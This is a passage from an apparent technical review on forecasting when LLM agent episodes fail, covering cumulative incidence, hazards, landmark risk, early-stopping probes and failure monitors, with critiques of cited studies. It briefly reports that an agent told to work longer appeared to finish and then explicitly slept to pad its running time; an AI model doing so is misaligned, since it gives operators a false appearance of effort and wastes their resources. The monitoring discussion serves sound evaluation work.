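The time to any ending is useful for reserving computing capacity, but it contains no information about failure. If every failure in the log had instead been a success at the same step, this time would still be 25.2, so its closeness to 24.7 is a coincidence.

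The figure of 35.3 steps comes from the Kaplan–Meier calculation in the previous section, so it depends on the same doubtful independence assumption. Deng and colleagues also point out that an analyst can imagine many such scenarios by setting the hazard of the competing event to zero or to some other value. Agent B from the previous section, with a failure hazard of 1% per step, would take 100 steps on average to fail if it could not succeed. If it instead succeeded as often as agent A, its episodes would last 11 steps on average and one in nine would fail. Anyone making a forecast of this kind has to state which scenario they assume.

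### The average among episodes that fail

The figure of 24.7 steps describes a group of episodes that nobody can identify while they are running. Of the 480 episodes still running at step 20, 120 fail by step 40, after an average of 14 more steps. Telling the operator that a running episode will fail in 14 steps would be wrong for the other 360. An accurate forecast would be a 25% chance of failure by step 40 and, if the episode fails by then, an average of 14 steps until failure.

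Without the probability of failure, the average failure step can hide a large improvement. Suppose an update to the agent turned half of the failures in each block into successes at the same step. The risk of failure by step 40 would fall from 25% to 12.5%, but the average failure step would still be 24.7.

The average also depends on when recording stops. If 48 of the 120 unfinished episodes went on to fail at step 50, the average would rise to 28.8.

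### Steps lost to failure

Restricted mean time lost combines how often failures happen with how early they come. *Improving precision of cumulative incidence estimates in randomized controlled trials* (2025) gives the formal definition, which for failure by a limit τ is

lost(τ) = E[(τ − *T*) × 1(failure by τ)],

where *T* is the step at which the episode ends and the last factor is 1 if it failed by the limit and 0 otherwise. This equals the area under the cumulative incidence curve up to τ. In the invented log, the curve stands at 0%, 5%, 13% and 20.2% during the four blocks, so the area is 10 × 0.382, or 3.8 steps. The same calculation for success gives 11.0 steps. Together with the 25.2 steps that an average episode runs, they add up to the 40 steps of the budget.

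The steps lost also equal the risk of failure times the average number of steps left when a failure occurs, here 0.25 × (40 − 24.7).

The measure comes from medicine, where it divides lost years of life among causes of death. In *Time-varying effect in the competing risks based on restricted mean time lost* (2023), breast cancer patients followed for 10.5 years lost an average of 0.9 years to death from breast cancer if their tumours had oestrogen receptors, and 2.4 years if their tumours lacked them. Unlike a Fine–Gray hazard ratio, this comparison does not require proportional hazards. *The use of restricted mean time lost under competing risks data* (2020) suggests reporting both measures, and *Restricted mean time lost for survival and competing risks data* (2026) describes R software for the calculation.

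The word "lost" can mislead for agents, because the 11.0 steps lost to success are steps saved by finishing the task early. Early failures also count for more than late ones, which makes sense for deaths but not always for agents. Over 40 steps, A loses 6.0 steps to failure and B loses 6.1, although a larger share of B's episodes fail, because A's failures come at step 9 on average and B's at step 18. An operator who pays for each step may prefer an early failure to a late one. Steps lost are a better measure for an agent whose running time is useful, such as a robot on patrol.

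*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, which studies agents that can take a smaller reward early, comes closest to using this measure for language-model agents. It reports that agents waited an average of 16.47 steps out of 20, which implies an average of 3.53 steps lost to claiming. But only 17.6% of agents claimed, so the average loss could be at most 3.52 steps, even if they all claimed at time zero. The study numbers the steps from 0 to 19, so it may have measured time only up to step 19. It also gives a median time to claiming of 17 steps, which cannot be the median over all agents because 82.4% never claimed. That figure may be an average of medians from different conditions.

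### What the record shows beyond its limit

If the deployed agent has no step limit, the 120 episodes cut off at step 40 would have continued, but the log doesn't show for how long. The mean episode length would be 26.4 steps if each of them had ended ten steps later, and 73.2 if each had run for another 400 steps.

Analysts usually use a model to estimate how long the unfinished episodes would have run. In the last block, half of the episodes that were still running ended. If that rate continued, the unfinished episodes would run for another 20 steps on average, and the overall mean would be 27.6. If the rate halved after step 40, the overall mean would be 30.0. Both models fit the log equally well because they differ only after step 40, where the log has no data.

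Quantiles are often safer targets than an unrestricted mean. More than half of all episodes had ended by step 20, so the median length is 20 steps regardless of what happened after step 40. The log also gives the median time to failure if episodes that never fail are assigned a failure time of infinity. That median is infinite, because at most 370 of the 1,000 episodes can ever fail. The step by which 10% of episodes have failed is 20, because 5% have failed by step 10 and 13% by step 20. A mean restricted to 40 steps is equally safe if the forecast states the limit.

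An average remaining time can also stay the same for as long as an episode runs. If the total hazard of ending is a constant *q* per step, the expected remaining time *E* satisfies

*E* = 1 + (1 − *q*) × *E*, so *E* = 1/*q*.

The agent always runs one more step, and with probability 1 − *q* it is then in the same position as before. B ends with probability 2% at each step, so its expected remaining time is 50 steps at the start and still 50 after it has run for 50 steps. A display that stays at 50 would be correct for B, even though it may look broken. With a 40-step budget, B's expected remaining time falls from 27.7 steps at the start to 16.6 at step 20, only because the budget is running out.

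### Remaining life of machines and running time of business cases

Engineers call how much longer a machine will work its "remaining useful life". Remaining useful life is easier to define than an agent's time to failure because most machines eventually wear out, whereas an agent can finish its task without failing.

*From Winding-Fault Geometry to Reliability* (2026), which studies faults in the windings of electric motors, compares two kinds of forecast. One fits a Weibull distribution to the lifetimes of earlier motors and calculates the chance that a still-running motor will survive the next period. The other estimates the severity of an individual motor's fault and predicts when it will cross a threshold. The paper uses the Weibull forecast as a population benchmark because it gives two motors of the same age the same forecast, even if one has a much worse fault. The threshold method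 can distinguish them, but it needs a measurable quantity that gets worse before failure, and an agent that fails by typing one destructive command may have no such quantity.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) takes the mean time between failures and the constant-rate curve e^(−λ*t*) from engineering, but replaces time with task duration. Like the half-life of agents, the resulting measures compare tasks of different lengths and do not give the time a running episode has left before it fails.

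Engineers often penalise a late warning more than an early one, because an unnecessary service usually costs less than a breakdown. A widely used score sets the penalty at e^(*d*/10) − 1 when the forecast of remaining life is *d* cycles too long and e^(*d*/13) − 1 when it is *d* cycles too short. For an error of 20 cycles, the penalty is 6.4 if the warning is late and 3.7 if it is early. This score would not work for B without a budget, because the expected penalty would be infinite whatever the forecast. The penalty for a forecast that is too short grows by about 8% with each further step the episode runs, while the chance that the episode is still running falls by only 2%.

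A penalty proportional to the error avoids this. If the penalty per step is nine times as large for a late forecast as for an early one, the best forecast is the 10% quantile, the step by which one in ten of the failures has happened. For the 250 episodes that fail in the invented log, this is step 10, well before the mean of 24.7. This forecast still applies only to episodes that fail.

Software that monitors business processes has the easier task of forecasting when a running case, such as an insurance claim, will end in any way. A simple method averages how much longer past cases took after reaching the same stage. This average is too short if it includes only finished cases. In the invented log, the episodes that were still running at step 20 and ended by step 40 took another 13.3 steps on average. Including the 120 unfinished episodes, counted up to the limit at step 40, raises the average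 to 15.0, and it would be higher still without a limit.

### Agents that forecast their own running time

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed a separate run of each task without a time limit. The timer stopped when the session ended, whether or not the agent had solved the task, so it measured time to the end of the session rather than time to failure.

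| Agent | Median forecast | Median running time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 2.6 times |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | 3.8 times |

Agents that forecast well could still make errors of this size. If the hazard were constant, a forecaster who knew it exactly and always gave the median would typically be wrong by a factor of 2.6. A forecaster who gave the mean would be too high 63% of the time, because a few very long runs raise the mean above most running times. Running times for a single task probably vary less than this, but the researchers did not repeat runs to check. Sol's forecasts averaged about three times its running times, which is more likely to be a real overestimate.

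The question "how long will it take?" also doesn't specify whether the answer should be a mean or a median, and the two can differ a lot when running times are this uneven.

An instruction can change an agent's running time without changing the result. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Astra to work longer on the same tasks, typically 16 times as long, it ran about 12 times as long, but its score improved on only 23% of tasks. In 14 of the 158 runs whose transcripts could be classified, it appeared to finish and then explicitly slept. A long remaining time may therefore mean only that the agent is waiting.

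In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), models also overestimated how long agentic tasks would take, by a factor of 5 to 10. In *BAGEN*, by contrast, all five models underestimated the remaining budget more often than they overestimated it in all four environments. But the models in *BAGEN* mainly estimated tokens, and did so at every turn, whereas those in the other two studies estimated clock time before the task began. Both results can hold, because a model may overestimate how long each token takes to write and still underestimate how many it will need.

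### Intervals and the chance of never finishing

In *BAGEN*, the researchers record a complete run, show the same model the run up to each turn, and ask how much more budget the task needs. The model gives a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, or answers that the task is impossible. The researchers score the intervals only on runs that succeed, so the target is the additional budget that successful runs need, paired with a yes-or-no forecast of success.

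Pairing the interval with a forecast of success is sensible because the interval alone would have the same defect as the 24.7-step figure. However, the forecasts of success were poor. In failed runs, the models still predicted that the task was feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

The interval score is harder to defend. An interval scores zero if it misses the true remaining time *R*. If it contains *R*, it scores 1 minus its width divided by *R*, or zero if that is negative. With 10 steps remaining, an interval of 8 to 12 scores 0.6, but one of 5 to 15 scores zero even though it contains the true value.

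For an agent like B, whose remaining time is very uncertain, this score rewards false precision. An interval with an 80% chance of containing B's remaining time runs from about 6 to 114 steps, and its expected score is close to zero. The interval with the highest expected score runs from about 40 to 65 steps and contains the true value less than one time in five. Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, is a better check for false precision, but wide intervals raise it easily. When a small model was trained to give intervals 1,000 tokens wide in Sokoban, more than 90% of them contained the true value, but their midpoints had a typical error of 170%. The paper's summary describes 47% coverage as a ceiling after further training, but that figure is also for Sokoban, and the paper's results for other environments include 56.7% and 78.5%.

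### Full distributions, and a framework that promises them

A full distribution of the remaining time is enough to calculate the other forecasts, including the chance that the failure never happens. The following distribution is for an episode still running at step 20 in the invented log.

| Steps from now (invented log) | Failed | Succeeded | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 35% | 50% |
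| 20 | 25% | 50% | 25% |

An ordinary interval for the time to failure is of little use here. Given the values in the table, an interval from the 10% to the 90% quantile would run from 10 steps to infinity.

In *ADE-PRF*, Liu (2026) claims to provide distributions of remaining time until failure for groups of language-model agents in commercial use. The framework combines 20 signals, such as tool use and response times, into a health score from 0 to 100. It then smooths the score, feeds it into a Cox model to obtain a distribution of failure times, and produces a single estimate with a confidence interval.

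The most important evidence for the distribution of remaining time until failure is missing. The survival curves show healthier systems lasting longer, but their caption labels them a hypothesis. The main accuracy figures are for forecasts of the health score eight hours ahead, not for the time of any failure. One summary also changes an accuracy "within ±10 points" to "within ±10 minutes", which makes an error in the score look like an error in time.

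The forecasts of the score are also little or no better than simple guesses. Liu acknowledges that the best method's average error, 1.228 points, is practically the same as the 1.229 points from assuming that the score will not change. The paper reports that 99.65% of forecasts were within ten points, but assuming no change would also be within ten points almost every time, because the score moved by ten points or more only twice in the roughly 13,400 records used to compare the methods. The best method predicted the direction of change correctly in 76.8% of cases, but the paper gives the same percentage for how often the score fell, so always predicting a fall would have done as well.

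The 15 days of data contain very few events from which to learn a failure time. Different passages give the number as two, four or nine, and these events are drops in the health score, not failed tasks. Fitting a distribution of failure times would require the recorded times of many failures, as well as records of the episodes that ended without a failure.

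## Landmark risk, the forecast updated while the episode runs

By step 20 of an episode, a forecast made at step 0 is out of date because it doesn't account for the agent having run for 20 steps without failing, or for what it did in them. Landmark risk is the fixed-horizon risk defined earlier, estimated at several steps of the same episode, called landmarks. At each landmark, a landmark model estimates the risk only for episodes still running, using their history so far. Ferrer, Putter and Proust-Lima (2018), in *Individual dynamic predictions using landmarking and joint modelling*, give the same definition for cancer patients, whose history consists mainly of repeated blood tests.

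| Landmark (invented log) | Still running | Fail within 20 steps | 20-step risk | Fail by step 40 | Risk of failing by step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 1,000 | 130 | 13% | 250 | 25% |
| Step 10 | 800 | 152 | 19% | 200 | 25% |
| Step 20 | 480 | 120 | 25% | 120 | 25% |

The 20-step risk nearly doubles while the risk of failing by step 40 stays the same, because the two windows cover different steps. At step 0, the 20-step window leaves out 120 of the 250 failures still to come. At step 10 it leaves out 48 of 200, and at step 20 it leaves out none, because both windows then end at step 40.

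The risk of failing by step 40 stays at 25% through the first two blocks because failures made up a quarter of the endings in each, so the episodes that ended had the same failure rate as those that remained. In the third block, failures made up 30% of the endings, and the risk drops to 20% at step 30.

"Failure soon" and "eventual failure" therefore need different labels. At step 0, the 120 episodes that fail after step 20 are negative examples of "failure soon" but positive examples of "eventual failure". A model trained on failure by step 40 should forecast 25% at step 0. Anyone who read 25% as the risk for the next 20 steps would expect 250 failures by step 20 instead of 130.

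These forecasts use only how long an episode has been running. Suppose the log also recorded tool errors, and 120 of the 480 episodes running at step 20 had an error in the previous ten steps. If 60 of those 120 fail by step 40, their risk is 50%. The other 60 failures come from the 360 episodes without a recent error, whose risk is about 17%. The average over all 480 is still 25%, but the operator can now tell which episodes need attention.

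### From episodes to stacked rows

To build the training data, an analyst first chooses the window and the landmarks. If the window is 20 steps and the log stops at step 40, landmarks at steps 0, 10 and 20 keep every window within the log. At each landmark, the analyst creates one row for each episode still running.

The row for a landmark step contains only what had been recorded by that step. A tool error at step 14 belongs in the row for step 20 but not in the row for step 10. If a signal has no reading at the landmark, the usual solution is to carry the last reading forward. *Random survival forests for dynamic predictions of a time-to-event outcome* (Pickett, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) does this. The label records whether the episode failed within the window, whose edge can be hard or smoothed.

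Stacking the three sets gives 1,000 + 800 + 480 = 2,280 rows, of which 402 are positive. An episode that fails in the third block has three rows, labelled 0, 1 and 1. An episode that succeeds in the second block has two rows, both labelled 0.

The same failure can appear as a positive in two rows because the windows overlap, whereas each failure appears only once in the rows used to fit a hazard. Treating the overlapping rows as independent would make the estimates look more precise than they are. *Software Application Profile* (Fries, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which describes a program for landmark models, therefore groups all of a patient's rows when fitting the model.

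A model fitted to the stacked rows also needs the landmark as a feature. With no features, it would forecast 402/2,280, or 17.6%, for every row, which is correct on average over the stack but wrong at all three landmarks. Adding a term for the landmark restores the separate risks of 13%, 19% and 25%.

The effect of a feature may change with the landmark too. An error at step 2 may be ordinary exploration, but an agent that makes one at step 35 has little time to fix it. Fries and colleagues allow for this by adding terms to the model that multiply a feature by the landmark time, and sometimes by the square of that time. They forecast the five-year risk of a second lung cancer in 3,844 patients, at diagnosis and one, two and three years later. One patient's forecast rose from 0.97% at diagnosis to 4.38% three years later, partly because the patient kept smoking and partly because the estimated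 effect of earlier radiotherapy grew with time.

Competing endings still matter at every landmark. When Fries and colleagues treated deaths as censoring, the forecasts were 1.5 to 5.3 times as high as those from a model that treated deaths as competing endings.

### Why episodes and tasks must stay together

Rows from one episode share an outcome and much of their history. If an episode's row for step 10 is in the training data and its row for step 20 is in the test data, a flexible model can identify the episode, perhaps by an unusual file name, and repeat the outcome from training. Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of modeling approaches for static and dynamic prediction*, studied infections from catheters and kept all rows from each hospital admission together in either the training or the test data, even if the patient had several catheters.

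Repeated runs of one task cause the same problem. Suppose an agent runs each of 100 tasks eight times, always succeeding at half of them and always failing at the rest. If every task has runs in both the training and test sets, a model that memorises each task's outcome will make perfect forecasts in the test but have no basis for forecasting a new task. Splitting by episode alone is a fair test only if the deployed agent will face those same tasks again.

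Keeping whole tasks together prevents this memorisation, although a model can still score well by learning which *kinds* of task are hard.

### Landmarking or joint modelling

The main alternative to landmarking is joint modelling, which describes both how the history develops and when the event happens. One equation describes how a signal, such as a blood marker, changes over time. Another gives the hazard, and terms specific to each individual link the two equations. An analyst fits the model once, to everyone's complete records, and can then use it to forecast at any step.

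Ferrer and colleagues compared joint modelling with landmarking on simulated prostate cancer patients. When the joint model had the correct form, its forecasts had smaller errors than the landmark models' at every combination of landmark and window. When they instead fitted a straight line to a marker that actually fell and later rose, the landmark models did much better at the first three of the four landmarks and about as well at the last. Even a slight error in the assumed curve removed nearly all of the joint model's advantage. The simulation generated its patients from a joint model, so if anything the comparison favoured joint modelling.

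Researchers seldom know what curve an agent's error messages or internal signals should follow, so landmarking is the safer default. It is also faster to compute. In simulations by Fries and colleagues, fitting a landmark model took less than 0.1 seconds, while one joint-modelling program needed more than four minutes for 3,000 individuals.

A disadvantage of landmarking is that forecasts made at different steps may be inconsistent. In the invented log, 5% of episodes fail in the first block and 80% are still running after it. A quarter of those still running fail by step 40, so the total risk of failing by step 40 is 25%. The landmark procedure doesn't ensure that a model's forecasts at steps 0 and 10 agree in this way.

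### A forecast that means different things on different days

The infection study shows how a landmark model's calibration can drift. Gao and colleagues used 30,862 catheter episodes from a Belgian hospital, of which 970 led to a bloodstream infection. On each day from 0 to 30, their models forecast the risk of infection within seven days. Death and discharge were the main competing events, and no outcomes were censored.

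The models ranked patients best around day 5, when the AUROC of most stacked models was about 0.74 to 0.75. The calibration slope, which should be 1, was above 1 for the stacked models before day 7, meaning that their forecasts were too close to the average. At later landmarks it was below 1, meaning that the forecasts were too extreme. In the model the researchers examined most closely, a forecast of 6% was generally too low at early landmarks and too high at late ones.

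One likely reason is that the models let the effect of only one of the 21 predictors, being in intensive care, change with the landmark. Gao and colleagues suggest looking for more such changes but did not test whether including them would correct the drift.

Fitting a separate model at each landmark lets every predictor's effect change from one landmark to the next, but leaves less data for each model. Pickett and colleagues do this with random survival forests, which average many decision trees and don't assume a particular form for the effects. In the infection study, separate Fine–Gray models ranked patients less accurately than the other methods from day 10 onwards, and fitting problems began on day 14. Fewer than 3% of the catheter episodes were still at risk after day 30. Data will also be scarce at the late steps of agent episodes if most runs finish early.

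Plain logistic regression did about as well overall as the models that used event times and accounted for competing endings. It counted death and discharge as "no infection", which was correct because every outcome was known. The Cox models treated these endings as censoring, and at catheter placement they forecast about 1.7 times as many infections as occurred. After day 14, however, logistic regression's average forecast moved away from the observed rate, while those of the stacked cause-specific and Fine–Gray models stayed stable.

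For agents with a fixed budget and complete records, logistic regression on stacked rows is a reasonable first choice. Its calibration needs checking at each landmark, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out when the landmarks are pooled.

### Stopping runs that are likely to fail

Whether a run is worth finishing depends on how it will end, even if the end is far away, so "eventual failure" is the right label for this decision. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used that label in *Doomed from the Start* to decide when to stop language-model agents early.

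After each of the agent's first six rounds, the monitor computes a score for eventual failure and aborts the run if the score exceeds that round's threshold. A round is one action and the response to it. The score comes from a probe, a small logistic regression that takes as input the language model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. Each round has its own probe, trained only on episodes still running at that round.

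The researchers tested three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, in two environments. In TextCraft, agents make items by following recipes and have up to 20 rounds. In WebShop, they look for a product that matches a request and have up to 10 rounds. Each of the six combinations of model and environment had 800 episodes. The researchers kept all runs of a task on the same side of every split.

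In this study, recall is the share of eventually successful runs that the monitor allows to finish. The table shows the percentage of generated tokens saved at two recall targets and the saving from the best policy that checks only once.

| Environment and agent | Saved at 90% recall | Saved at 95% recall | Best single check at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
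| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 17.2% | 22.0% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 26.8% | 29.9% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 20.6% | 19.2% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 13.6% | 2.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 41.5% | 8.3% |

Checking several times helps because failures become predictable at different rounds in different settings. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.59 at the first round to 0.90 at the third. For Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, it was already 0.86 at the first round.

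But each check is another chance to stop a good run. Suppose two checks each pass 98 out of 100 runs that would succeed. If both reject the same two runs, 98 survive, but if they reject different runs, only 96 do. Overall recall therefore depends on how much the rejections overlap as well as on each check's pass rate. With six such checks, it could be anywhere from 88% to 98%.

Late checks also put fewer successes at risk. In the invented log, 240 of the 630 successful episodes are still running after step 20. If a check at that point wrongly stops 2% of them, it loses about five runs, or 0.8% of all successes. A check at step 0 with the same error rate would lose about 13.

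Ruan and colleagues therefore chose the thresholds jointly. They tried 46,656 combinations of pass rates on a separate set of tasks. Among the combinations with recall at least two percentage points above the target, they kept the one that saved the most tokens. Average recall on the test tasks was then within 2.4 points of the target in every case. A single application of the method is less certain to reach the target. In a check on TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, recall fell short in up to four of 20 random splits, even with the two-point margin.

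To certify a recall of at least 99% with 95% confidence, an operator needs 299 fresh successful runs, none of which the monitor stops. If the true recall were 99%, the chance that *n* successful runs would all survive would be 0.99^*n*, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 299.

Some of the savings come from stopping runs that would have succeeded. For many operators, tokens per completed task is a fairer measure. At 90% recall, the best result in the table cuts this by about 56%, since it keeps 90% of the successes with 39.8% of the tokens. The weakest cuts it by about 16%. The researchers did not measure running time or money, or test what happens when the saved tokens are used for new attempts.

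The probes behind the table's figures received both activations and behavioural features, such as message length and earlier error messages, but activations alone did as well at the 95% target. Behavioural features alone did worse. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, they saved 9.9% of tokens at that target, compared with 41.6% for activations alone. An operator who uses a model only through a commercial interface may have no access to its activations, in which case this method would probably save fewer tokens.

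Once such a monitor is in use, it also stops the runs that look worst before their outcomes are known, which can bias the data for the next monitor. Letting a random share of the flagged runs continue would show how often the monitor is wrong and provide outcomes for retraining.

### Halfway through a run of unknown length

A monitor that counts steps during an episode cannot determine when the episode is halfway through, because that depends on when it will end. In the invented log, 800 episodes are still running after step 10. Of these, 320 will end at step 20 and are halfway through, 240 will end at step 30 and are a third of the way through, and 240 will stop at step 40 and are a quarter of the way through.

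Knowing the fraction would also give information about the outcome. An episode that is halfway through at step 20 will stop at step 40, and only 72 of the 240 episodes that stop there (30%) succeed. The success rate among all 480 episodes running at step 20 is 50%.

Comparing episodes at their halfway points can make a useless monitor appear to work. Suppose a monitor outputs only the current step number. At any fixed step, every running episode gets the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. At the halfway point, however, the score is half the episode's final length, and longer episodes in the log succeed less often. If exhausted runs count as failures, the AUROC there is 0.68, although the step number contains no information about what the agent has done.

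Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this relative clock in *Last Step Matters* to test when an agent's uncertainty begins to predict failure. Five language models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, searched the web to answer questions from three difficult benchmarks. The agents stated their confidence at every step, and the researchers also calculated uncertainty from word probabilities. Halfway through the runs, no measure had an average AUROC above 0.60, and using the lowest confidence up to that point raised the best result only to 0.62. At completion, stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85.

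These figures describe finished runs and do not give the accuracy of a live monitor at step 10 or 20. Comparing runs at different steps can inflate the AUROC, as with the step counter, or lower it, for example if confidence tends to rise with time and longer runs fail more often. The analysis also includes only runs of at least 11 steps, and at step 5 nobody knows whether a run will last that long.

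More importantly, the agents in the main experiments estimated how likely the current *step* was to bring in useful information. A search can be useful even in a run that eventually fails. Li and colleagues call the agents overconfident because they averaged 77% confidence at the halfway point while only 31% of the runs succeeded, but these two percentages refer to different events.

The researchers also tried two other prompts with one of the models on two of the benchmarks, and again found weak early prediction and a sharp rise at the end. Those prompts asked whether continuing along the *current path* would lead to the correct answer. But agents often change path, which is the study's explanation for the weak early signal. On the benchmark BrowseComp, 87% of runs contained at least one change, and the average was 8.5 per run. None of the three prompts asked for the probability that the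 agent would eventually succeed. An agent on a hopeless path that expects to find a better one should give a higher probability of eventual success than of success on its current path.

The record may therefore contain more early evidence of failure than the agents reported. A second language model read partial runs of one agent on BrowseComp, looking for signs such as repeated failed searches. Its AUROC at the halfway point was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. The agents' confidence was more informative in coding tasks, where the halfway AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. The claim in the paper's subtitle, that early uncertainty "cannot predict failure in long-horizon agents", is broader than these results support.

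The finding about the last step is easier to use because an operator can see when an agent submits its answer. By then the monitor is detecting a failure, too late to save steps in that run, but low confidence can still trigger a new attempt. Li and colleagues compared this policy with one that made the agent reconsider whenever its confidence dropped during a run. Restarting after low final confidence gave better accuracy for a similar number of steps, with both models tested and on all three benchmarks. This result does not depend on the relative clock. However, neither policy stopped weak runs early, so the comparison does not show whether doing so would save more steps.

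### Early alarms without a false-alarm rate

*TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also divides by the final length, but it measures when an alarm comes. Its monitor follows customer-service conversations in τ²-Bench and scores each step by the largest of several warning signs, including unlikely wording, repetition and a mismatch between a tool call and its result. For each failed run, *TRACER* takes the first step at which the score crossed a threshold and divides it by the run's length.

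With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the monitor flagged 68.0% of failed airline tasks, 97.3% of failed retail tasks and 97.4% of failed telecom tasks within the first 20% of the run. The best competing measure reached 56.0%, 66.2% and 82.1%, in the same order.

Those percentages cover only runs that failed. If every run had at least five steps, a monitor that always raised an alarm at the first step would flag every failed run within its first 20%. Tayebati and colleagues don't report the matching share of successful runs that crossed the threshold, so we can't tell from the results whether their monitor detected trouble or just raised alarms early. Typical alarms for the two Gemini models came between 3.3% and 12.5% of the way through, and 3.3% of a 30-step conversation is the first step.

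The monitor's whole-run scores suggest that false alarms could be common. On the retail tasks, these scores had an AUROC of 0.673, so any threshold on them that caught 97.3% of failures would also flag at least 30% of successes. The actual false-alarm rate could differ because the alarms use the score as it stands during the run. The competing measures may have raised alarms later because their thresholds were stricter, in which case they might also have raised fewer false alarms.

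Reporting an alarm's timing as a percentage of the run also hides the lead time. An alarm at 20% leaves eight steps in a ten-step run and 40 in a 50-step run. A person who needs ten steps to take over would be too late in the first case.

Both groups could test live forecasts using the runs they already have. At each of steps 5, 10 and 20, they could take every run still going, whatever its eventual length, and compare its score at that step with whether it fails in the next ten steps. Where budgets differ between tasks, a fraction of the *budget* would work as a landmark, because the operator knows the budget in advance. An event, such as the agent's third failed tool call, can also be a landmark if the monitor can detect it when it happens.

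## Which target fits which decision

The five prediction targets are different quantities. They differ in whether the result is a probability, a rate or a time, in when someone makes the forecast, and in how they treat episodes that end in something other than failure.

| Target | Quantity | Time of the forecast | Episodes that end another way | Example (invented log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-horizon risk | Probability | One stated step | Count as not failing | 5% within ten steps of the start |
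| Cause-specific hazard | Rate per step or block | Any step, for episodes that reach it | Leave the risk set | 20% in steps 31–40 |
| Cumulative incidence | Probability, as a curve over steps | The start | Stay in the denominator | 25% by step 40 |
| Remaining time | Number of steps | The start or later | Depends on the version | 15 steps from step 20 to any ending or the limit |
| Landmark risk | Probability | Several steps, using the history so far | Drop out if they ended before the landmark, otherwise count as not failing | 25% from step 20 to step 40 |

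Fixed-horizon risk, cumulative incidence and landmark risk are the same kind of probability with different starting points and windows. The hazard and the remaining time are different quantities, and a study may need both. For example, *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* uses a hazard regression to compare experimental conditions and a restricted mean to describe how long agents waited.

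### Matching decisions to targets

| Decision | Main target | What else would serve, or is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to start a task, or which agent gets it | Cumulative incidence of failure and of success over the budget | Fixed-horizon risks from step 0, with the budget as the window, are the same numbers |
| How many steps to allow | Both incidence curves | The hazards of all endings, which give the same curves |
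| Whether to stop or hand over a running episode | Landmark risk of failure and of success up to the limit | Time to any ending, if steps cost money |
| Where in an episode failures arise | Cause-specific hazard | Failures added in each block, if totals matter more |
| When a reviewer should be available | Cumulative incidence for a rota, fixed-horizon risk for a live call | A low quantile of the time to failure |

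An operator deciding whether to start a task has no episode history yet and will bear the result of the whole episode. Suppose a success gains V, a failure loses C, and an unfinished task gains nothing. An episode in the invented log is then worth 0.63V − 0.25C on average, so starting one is worthwhile if C is below 2.52V. To choose between agents, the operator can compare their average values on the same tasks and budget. Comparing failure hazards instead could lead the operator to choose the wrong agent. For example, agent B has half of A's hazard but fails more often over 40 steps.

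To set the step budget, the operator needs to know how much each additional block raises the rates of success and failure. The second block adds 24 percentage points of success and 8 of failure, so it is worth allowing if C is below 3V. The third adds 16.8 and 7.2 points, so it is worth allowing only if C is below 2.33V. The fourth adds 7.2 and 4.8, which lowers the limit to 1.5V. If C is 2V, the best budget is therefore 30 steps, although more episodes would succeed with 40. This assumes that agents behave the same way under the shorter budget.

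An engineer deciding where to add a safety check may prefer the hazard. Of the episodes examined at the start of the last block, one in five will fail during that block, compared with one in ten for the second block. But the second block has more failures in total, so if checks use few resources, the number of failures in each block is the better guide.

Published curves may show neither cumulative incidence nor hazard. Zhao and colleagues plot the share of failed coding runs only that had made their decisive error by each step, and half had done so by step 7. Since 1,184 of the 1,794 runs failed, the cumulative incidence at step 7 is about 33% of all runs. Calculating a hazard would also require the number of runs still going without a decisive error at each step, including those that later succeeded.

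A reviewer's rota depends on how many episodes are running at once. If 1,000 episodes from the invented log start together, the reviewer faces 50, 80, 72 and 48 failures in successive blocks, so the second block is the busiest. If another 1,000 start in every block, 250 fail in each block from the fourth onwards, so only the total incidence matters for staffing.

Deciding whether to call a reviewer to a running episode requires either a fixed-horizon risk, with a window longer than the reviewer's response time, or a quantile of the time to failure. The quantile must count episodes that never fail as having an infinite time to failure. A 10% quantile of eight steps then means the same as a 10% risk of failure within eight steps.

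### Stopping a run at step 20

Of the 480 episodes still running at step 20 of the invented log, 25% will fail, 50% will succeed and 25% will exhaust the budget. Letting one run to the limit is worth

0.50V − 0.25C,

while stopping it is worth nothing. Ignoring running costs, stopping therefore pays only if C exceeds 2V. An operator who loses as much from a failure as a success brings in should let these episodes continue, although half of them will not succeed.

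For this decision, the operator needs the incidence of success as well as the risk of failure. Suppose a monitor found two groups of episodes, each with a 25% risk of failure. In one group 70% succeed and 5% exhaust the budget, and in the other 5% succeed and 70% exhaust it. If C equals V, letting an episode continue gains 0.45V on average in the first group and loses 0.20V in the second. A monitor that forecasts only failure would give both groups the same score.

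If each step costs *c*, the operator must also subtract the cost of the remaining steps. Episodes still running at step 20 last another 15 steps on average, so continuing is worth 0.50V − 0.25C − 15*c*. If *c* is 1% of V, stopping is better once C exceeds 1.4V.

Stopping is worth something when a person takes over the task. If that person's work is worth 0.4V after subtracting the cost of their time, handing over is better than continuing whenever C is above 0.4V, again ignoring running costs.

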